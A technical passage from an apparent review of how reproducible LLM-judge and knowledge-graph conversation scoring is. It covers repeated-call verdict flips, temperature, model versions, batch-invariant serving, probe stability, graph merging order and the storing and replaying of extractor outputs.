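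Averages were much more stable than individual verdicts. Gemini put the same models in the top three in all ten Arena-Hard runs, but the members of Sonnet 4.5's top three changed in at least half of the comparisons between runs. A team can probably ignore most flips when comparing two chatbots over hundreds of conversations, but not when it raises an alarm after a single bad turn.

Other studies report similar or larger differences, depending on the task. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, repeated each call ten times with nine models, mostly on borderline cases such as possibly unsafe replies. The share of verdicts that differed from the first ranged from 1.1% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 11.7% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning. Grok-4.1 without reasoning had a rate of 3.1%. Reasoning may explain that gap, but random sampling could too, because models that don't accept a temperature setting ran at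 their default.

The kind of judgment can matter more than the temperature. In Frohn's study, the judges decided whether students had met specific criteria, with examples of correct and incomplete answers. Even at temperature 1, repeated calls agreed at κ = 0.89–0.97. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that when a judge marked 60 essay scripts six times at temperature 0, no script got the same total every time. The totals had an average standard deviation of about 3 marks out of 100, and some varied by up to 15. The judge's rankings were also much closer to its own earlier rankings than to the human ones, so repeating the calls would not have made the marks valid.

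*Rating Roulette* (2025) found that two judges scored summaries fairly consistently for coherence and factual consistency but very inconsistently for fluency. A developer should therefore measure a judge's consistency separately for each criterion in a rubric.

More recent judges can be very consistent on some tasks. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) repeated identical prompts for four judges and compared 1,152 scores for each. Seven scores changed for GPT-5.5, eight for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12 for Claude Opus 4.5 and none for Gemma 4 26B. At most about 1% of a judge's scores changed, even though the call format also changed for most prompts.

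### How many repeats are enough?

Repeating a call and taking the majority verdict works well when one verdict is much more likely than any other. If a judge gives one verdict 90% of the time, the majority of three independent calls gives that verdict 97% of the time. If the judge gives it only 60% of the time, the majority gives it 65% of the time with three calls and 75% with 11.

Yagubyan measured a judge's consistency at temperature 1, using the majority answer from 50 calls as the reference. A single call matched the reference 86.6% of the time on average. Reaching 90% took three calls, and reaching 95% took 11. For the less stable half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15 calls, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. The reference was the judge's own usual answer, so these figures don't measure accuracy.

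Ayyagari recommends at least five calls per item for published leaderboards. Five identical verdicts are still weak evidence that an item is stable, because the judge could plausibly give a different verdict up to 45% of the time. For live monitoring, a cheaper approach is to make one call per turn and repeat it only when the score is close to the alarm threshold. This misses turns where a rare bad run produces a wrong score far from the threshold.

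A developer should also check that an apparent flip is a real change in the judge's verdict. In an early test by Ayyagari, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies contained no readable verdict, mostly because the judge had repeated itself until it reached the output limit. A program that silently counted these replies as failures would have made the judge look much less consistent than it was. Requiring a fixed format with a separate verdict field almost eliminated such replies.

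### What customers of a provider can control

The usual advice to set the temperature to 0 no longer works for every judge. According to Frohn, the GPT-5.4 models accept a temperature setting only when reasoning is off, and Google advises against changing the temperature of Gemini 3 models. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automated grading, GPT-5 had to run at temperature 1. Over five runs, GPT-5 gave three of 23 students the same total every time, while GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 did so for 15. A single student's total varied by up to five points with GPT-5 and up to one point with GPT-4.1. The two models differ in other ways, so temperature may not be the only cause.

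Services that sit between the developer and the provider can hide the sampling settings. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, three judges ran through a service that chose the temperature and seed and did not report them, so nobody could repeat those calls exactly, even with the original prompts.

Using a fixed model version prevents larger changes. Some model names are aliases, which the provider can later point to a newer model. In Ayyagari's test, switching the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 reversed the order of about five of the 45 pairs of models on Arena-Hard. A dated version name avoids this kind of switch, but the provider may still change its hardware or serving software without changing the name. Providers also retire old versions. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one disappeared from the platform during the study.

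To detect such changes, a developer can have the judge score a fixed set of conversations several times at setup, then rescore the same set later. If the later scores differ from the original ones by more than the original ones differed from each other, the judge or the service has probably changed. The set should include close calls, because small changes would not show up in the scores for obvious cases.

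Developers who need identical results can run an open model themselves with batch-invariant software. They also have to keep the same model files, software version and type of GPU, since Thinking Machines Lab warns that changing the hardware or software can change the numerical results. One deterministic call that takes 34% longer uses much less compute than five ordinary calls. But a deterministic judge gives the same verdict every time even when two scores are almost tied, so developers still need token probabilities or repeated calls with different seeds to find out which verdicts were close.

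## Which parts of an incremental pipeline are still not reproducible?

An incremental scorer such as SKG-Eval calls a language model once per turn and does the rest with ordinary code. The model call is the part most likely to vary, for the same reasons a judge call does. Embeddings can also change with server load, and the code's output can depend on the order in which data arrives. Because the scorer keeps its results, a difference in turn 5 can still affect the score in turn 50.

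### What "deterministic" means for SKG-Eval

A pipeline has conditional determinism if it guarantees the same scores only as long as the outputs of its language-model step stay the same. If E is everything the extractor returned and g is the rest of the pipeline, the score is

S = g(E)

Conditional determinism means that g always gives the same score S for the same extraction E. Two runs can therefore give different scores only if their extractions differ, so S changes at most as often as E. Conditional determinism doesn't tell us how often E changes.

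Shil and Samui set a stricter goal in their problem statement, which requires the same score whenever the dialogue, the embedding model and the extractor are the same. But their proof also assumes that the extractor's outputs are the same. They acknowledge this in several places, calling the method "quasi-deterministic" in the abstract and later making an exception for "the (off-line, low-temperature) extractor". Only the cost table lists SKG-Eval as "deterministic" without qualification.

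It is unfair to compare that label for SKG-Eval with the GPT-4o judges' standard deviations in the same table, because those include variation in the model's output and the label does not. A GPT-4o judge would also have a standard deviation of zero if its replies were held fixed. Shil and Samui ran the extractor at temperature 0, but they don't report how often it returned the same triples when run again. The accurate label is "conditionally deterministic", with an unknown amount of variation from the extractor.

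Amirmoshiri, Sahneh and Jangjou (2026) make the same qualification in *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence*. They built a knowledge graph from pharmaceutical development reports and describe everything after extraction as reproducible "given fixed extraction output". When they ran extraction twice on one document, they got 94 and 91 entities. At temperature 0, they got 83 and 86. Two runs per setting are too few to show whether the lower temperature helped, but they show that it didn't make extraction repeatable.

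### The pipeline, component by component

| Component | Does identical input guarantee identical output? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript formatting | Yes | Fixed message order, no timestamps or random IDs, no text read from images |
| Extractor or judge call | Usually not | Deterministic serving on fixed hardware and software, or stored replies |
| Parsing and retries | Parsing yes, retries no | Each retry is a new model call |
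| Embedding model | Not always | Same model, hardware and software, and no dependence on batch size |
| Similarity thresholds | Yes | Exactly the same similarities, since a tiny change can reverse the result |
| Graph update | Yes | Fixed order, exact search and a fixed rule for ties |
| Rule-based scoring | Yes | Same graph, rules and word lists |
| Aggregation | Yes | Same turn-level scores, added in the same order |

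*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) reports the most thorough test of a whole pipeline. The pipeline extracts text from documents, embeds passages, retrieves the ones relevant to a requirement, and has an open model, Gemma 4 31B, judge whether the documents meet it. Suzuki stored a hash of the output at every stage, so the first hash that differs between two runs identifies the stage where they diverged. Suzuki works for the company that sells the pipeline. The pipeline doesn't score conversations, but it shares most of its components with an incremental scorer.

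Ordinary text came out identical in every run, even on a different model of GPU. A neural network read the scanned pages, and when Suzuki ran it without batch invariance, the text changed in 13 of the 42 documents with scanned pages. If customers send screenshots, the transcript may therefore vary before it reaches the extractor.

Incremental scoring also sends the model a much shorter prompt, but this doesn't seem to make the replies repeatable. Suzuki tested seven commercial models, each through two services. With whole documents in the prompt, all 14 model-service combinations gave different replies to at least one of 70 prompts, and 12 changed at least one verdict. With prompts under 9,000 characters, nine of the 14 still changed their reply on 48 or 49 of the 49 prompts. Many of these differences were probably only in the wording of the explanation.

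But the content also varied. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 of 70 long prompts and cited different passages on 23. This variation in details matters more for an extractor, because the details are its whole output, while a judge can reach the same verdict from different details.

Two studies repeated extraction on the same text and got different results. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares extractions by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap over three extractions was 0.89 for reasoning written by one model and 0.79 for reasoning written by another. With about 25 claims per extraction, an overlap of 0.79 means that two runs share roughly 22 claims and each has three that the other lacks. In *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025), a limitation that a speaker mentioned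 in an interview appeared in only seven of ten extractions. That test varied the temperature on purpose, so it probably overstates the variation at a fixed temperature.

Parsing a given reply always produces the same result, but the program also has to handle replies it can't parse. In Suzuki's main test, 39 of about 2,800 calls to two OpenAI models reached the output limit without a readable answer. If SKG-Eval's program treated such a reply as an empty list of triples, turn 5 of the shop chat, with a relevance of 0.80, would score 0.90 instead of the 0.40 it gets when the extractor returns the conflicting return period. Retrying the call avoids this error, but the retry may return different triples from those another run got on its first call.

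Embeddings can vary between runs even though embedding models generate no text. When Suzuki computed them without batch invariance, the vectors for 332–336 of 337 documents changed between a run on its own and two simultaneous runs. Computing one text at a time with deterministic software made them identical. A developer can do the same for SKG-Eval, whose embedding model is small enough to run on an ordinary processor.

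### A fixed classifier can change its verdict

Small changes like these in a model's internal numbers can reverse a classifier's verdict even if the classifier never changes. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how often this happens with activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. Developers use probes to monitor for deception or misuse because they add almost no computation when the model is already running.

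Khatri trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri then changed the batch size or the number format and compared the probes' verdicts on each text before and after the change.

| Test | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| End of the prompt, all changes | 0.076% |
| End of the prompt, only the batch size changed, BF16 | 0.14% |
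| After 20 generated tokens, all changes | 2.76% |
| Same, where the generated text matched | 0.15% |
| Same, where the generated text differed | 12.9% |
| All positions, only the batch size changed, FP32 | 0 of 201,960 |

At 0.14% per turn, two runs over a 100-turn conversation would have about a 13% chance of differing on at least one turn, if the changes were independent. This risk is small compared with the extractor's, provided the probe reads a fixed transcript. A classifier that reads the extractor's fresh output is less reproducible, because that text may differ between runs.

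A developer who checks only accuracy could miss most of these changes. After 20 generated tokens, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points on average because about as many verdicts became right as became wrong.

Khatri also found that changing the batch size in BF16 altered which stored examples were nearest to a given one, so scorers that look up the closest stored item may be less stable than these probes. Khatri tested only batches of 4 to 16 and two fairly easy tasks, so the rates could be higher on a busy server or with harder judgments.

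### Merging and the order of updates

Merging graph nodes involves a lookup and a threshold. In Khatri's two larger models, changing the batch size in BF16 typically moved the internal vectors by about 1% of their length. If two label embeddings each moved that much, a cosine similarity of 0.80 could change by at most about 0.012. The usual change would be much smaller, because the errors point in many directions. Rounding can therefore prevent a merge only if the similarity was already close to the threshold.

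The order of updates can matter more. Suppose "headset" has a similarity of 0.87 with both "headphones" and "earbuds", which have a similarity of only 0.60 with each other. If "headset" enters the graph first, the program merges the other two into it. If "headphones" enters first, the program merges "headset" into it, but "earbuds" becomes a separate node.

In a live chat, results are added to the graph in the order of the turns. But a developer who processes all turns of a finished chat in parallel, and adds each result when it arrives, could get a different graph every time. Python also normally changes how it hashes text each time it starts, which can change the order in which a program goes through a set of names. Amirmoshiri and colleagues switched this off for their runs at temperature 0. Shil and Samui also don't specify which node to use when a new label is similar enough to several,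 so a developer has to choose a rule, such as using the most similar node and breaking ties by age.

Approximate search is another avoidable source of variation. Large databases often use it to find similar embeddings without comparing every pair. When Suzuki rebuilt an approximate search index from the same data with Elasticsearch's default settings, 3 of 33 searches returned different results. Exact search gave the same results every time. A 100-turn conversation needs only about 124,000 comparisons, so there is little reason to use approximate search.

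### How a small difference spreads

Suppose the extractor reads turn 5 of the shop chat in two runs. It returns (headphones, return period, 14 days) in the first and (present, return period, 14 days) in the second. Both readings are reasonable, because the customer has just called the headphones a present.

In the first run, the program compares the new return period with the one from turn 2 and finds the contradiction, so the turn scores 0.40. In the second run, "present" is probably well below the merging threshold of 0.80, so the program creates a new node and never compares the two facts. With a relevance of 0.80 and a consistency of 0.65, the turn scores 0.83. Different names for the same thing are a realistic problem. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025), which repeatedly had a model write out its own knowledge, describes the results as "consistent but variably expressed".

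Under the quarantine rule, a much smaller difference between runs can affect later turns. Suppose turn 5 contradicts turn 2 and is a poor answer, with a relevance of 0.43 and a coherence of 0.08. It adds two nodes, one with a fact edge to an older node and one with only a semantic edge. The extractor gives the second node an importance of 0.8 in both runs, but gives the first 0.7 in one run and 0.6 in the other. The weighted averages are then 0.402 and 0.399.

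In the first run, the gate lowers the score to exactly 0.40, which is not low enough for quarantine, so the 14-day return period stays in the graph. In the second run, the program quarantines the turn. If the assistant goes back to saying 30 days in turn 8, the program finds a conflict with turn 5 in the first run and scores turn 8 at 0.40. In the second run, it finds no conflict and could score turn 8 at 0.90, so a difference of 0.003 in turn 5 could lead to a difference of 0.50 in turn 8.

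Session-level scores can also vary substantially. Two developers working from identical triples could score the breakfast dialogue 0.53 or 0.42, depending on whether they apply the gate to turn 3. If the drift detector had not fired on that turn, the score would be about 0.57.

Over a long conversation, even a very reliable extractor is unlikely to repeat itself exactly. If each extraction repeats with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all 100 do so with probability

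0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Raising this to 0.95 would require each extraction to repeat with a probability of about 0.9995. Even 0.99 may be optimistic. The overlaps in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* imply that about 88–94% of claims reappeared in a second extraction. If triples reappeared at the same rate, a turn with five of them would repeat exactly about 54–74% of the time. Those extractions came from longer texts, so extractions from short chat turns may repeat more often.

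A full-prefix judge that never sees its earlier verdicts does not accumulate differences this way. If its verdict has a 1% chance of differing between two runs at each turn, the runs disagree on an average of one turn in a 100-turn conversation. If the extractor has the same 1% chance and its differences stay in the graph, the program scores an average of about 37 of the 100 turns against graphs that differ between the runs. Any of those differences could affect a score, though many never will.

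One advantage of the graph is that once it contains the 30-day return period, every later comparison in that run uses the same fact. A full-prefix judge could treat turn 2 as a firm promise in one call and overlook it in the next, so its scores may fluctuate more within a run.

### Storing and replaying model outputs

The cheapest remedy is to save every reply from the extractor, together with a hash of the exact prompt and a record of the model and settings. The program can then reproduce a score by reading the saved replies instead of calling the model. It should also save the embeddings, because recomputing them on another machine could change them.

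Replay is also useful for testing changes. A developer could apply the gate both ways, or try several merging thresholds, without paying for another model call. Any difference in the scores would then come from the change, not from a new extraction. If someone corrects the text of turn 3, only that turn needs a new extraction, because SKG-Eval's extractor receives one turn at a time. The program can rebuild the rest of the graph from the saved replies.

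Replay makes a score auditable but doesn't make it correct. If the extractor missed the return period in turn 2, every replay will miss the contradiction in turn 5 and give the same high score. An auditor can still see that the triple is missing and why the score was wrong. Suzuki also points out that stored outputs preserve what a system produced but can't show that it would produce the same thing today.

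If a model chooses which old facts to retrieve from a saved graph, the developer has to save those choices as well as the graph. In *RLM-on-KG* (2026), a language model searched a stored graph for evidence to answer questions. The F1 score varied by about two percentage points between runs on 50 questions, even though the graph and its identifiers stayed the same and the temperature was 0.

### Fixing versions and serving the model deterministically

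A developer who wants new runs to match old ones has to keep the same model name, prompt, embedding model, thresholds, word lists and software. The service that provides the model can also affect the result. At temperature 0, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its reply on 31 of Suzuki's 70 prompts through Anthropic's service, but on only two through Amazon's.

A test run on a single day can make a judge look more reproducible than it is. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in all five runs on each of two days, but its verdicts differed between the days on one or two prompts, depending on the service. The model's name was the same on both days. Developers should therefore repeat such tests on different days.

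Running an open model with batch-invariant software gives much stronger guarantees. Suzuki's pipeline produced identical outputs at every stage for 337 documents and 776 assessments, even after interruptions, changes of order and a move to another machine with the same GPU model. In a separate test, batch invariance made the judgment model 18% slower.

These guarantees held for only one configuration. On a different Nvidia GPU, 34 of the 776 verdicts changed. On the original GPU, lowering the number of tokens the server processes at once from 16,600 to 4,096 changed 114–122 replies when eight requests ran together, even in batch-invariant mode. Suzuki also couldn't run one of the Qwen models in that mode, so a developer should check that the software supports the extractor in that mode before building a pipeline around it. Nobody outside Suzuki's company has reproduced these results yet.

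### Repeating the extraction

When a pipeline can't be repeated exactly, a developer can measure how much the score varies and report that variation with the score. The simplest way is to process the whole conversation several times, starting each time from an empty graph, and report the median and range of the session-level scores. Repeating only the last turn would miss differences that entered the graph in earlier turns. In the breakfast dialogue, a score of 0.53 with a range of 0.42–0.57 would be a poor basis for ranking two assistants.

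The overlap between sets of triples is also useful, but it can make the pipeline look more stable than it is. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, two summary measures of the whole graph had standard deviations of only about 3–6% of their averages, even though some claims changed in every comparison. SKG-Eval's coherence score depends on the single strongest contradiction, so one missing triple can change it completely.

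Combining several extractions can recover facts that one of them misses. If each extraction independently finds a given fact 70% of the time, two runs with one extraction each disagree about that fact 42% of the time. If each run keeps every fact found in any of three extractions, it finds the fact 97% of the time, and two runs disagree about 5% of the time. This triples the extraction cost and keeps any claim that the model invented in just one extraction. Keeping only facts found at least twice filters out many invented claims, but it finds the real fact only 78% of the time.

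Making the extraction task easier may also help. In *ATOM* (Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues, 2025), a language model splits a text into short, single-fact statements, and another call then turns them into graph entries. *ATOM* reports about 33% better stability than baseline methods, measured by the overlap between runs. Splitting is itself a model call, so some variation remains.

### Leaving a margin around thresholds

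A developer can also avoid hard cutoffs for close calls. If a new label's similarity to an old node is between 0.77 and 0.83, the program can score the turn with and without the merge. If the two scores lead to different verdicts, it can send the original turns to a judge. For quarantine, the program could gradually reduce the weight of a turn's facts as the turn's score falls from 0.45 to 0.35. A score of 0.399 instead of 0.402 would then change the weight by only about 0.03.

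A margin also has a cutoff, so similarities of 0.769 and 0.771 still get different treatment. This usually causes only an unnecessary check or a missed one, which is less serious than silently dropping a fact. But a margin wide enough for rounding errors won't catch a changed name. The similarity between "present" and "headphones" is probably far below 0.80, and a margin wide enough to include that pair would send a large share of unrelated pairs to the judge.
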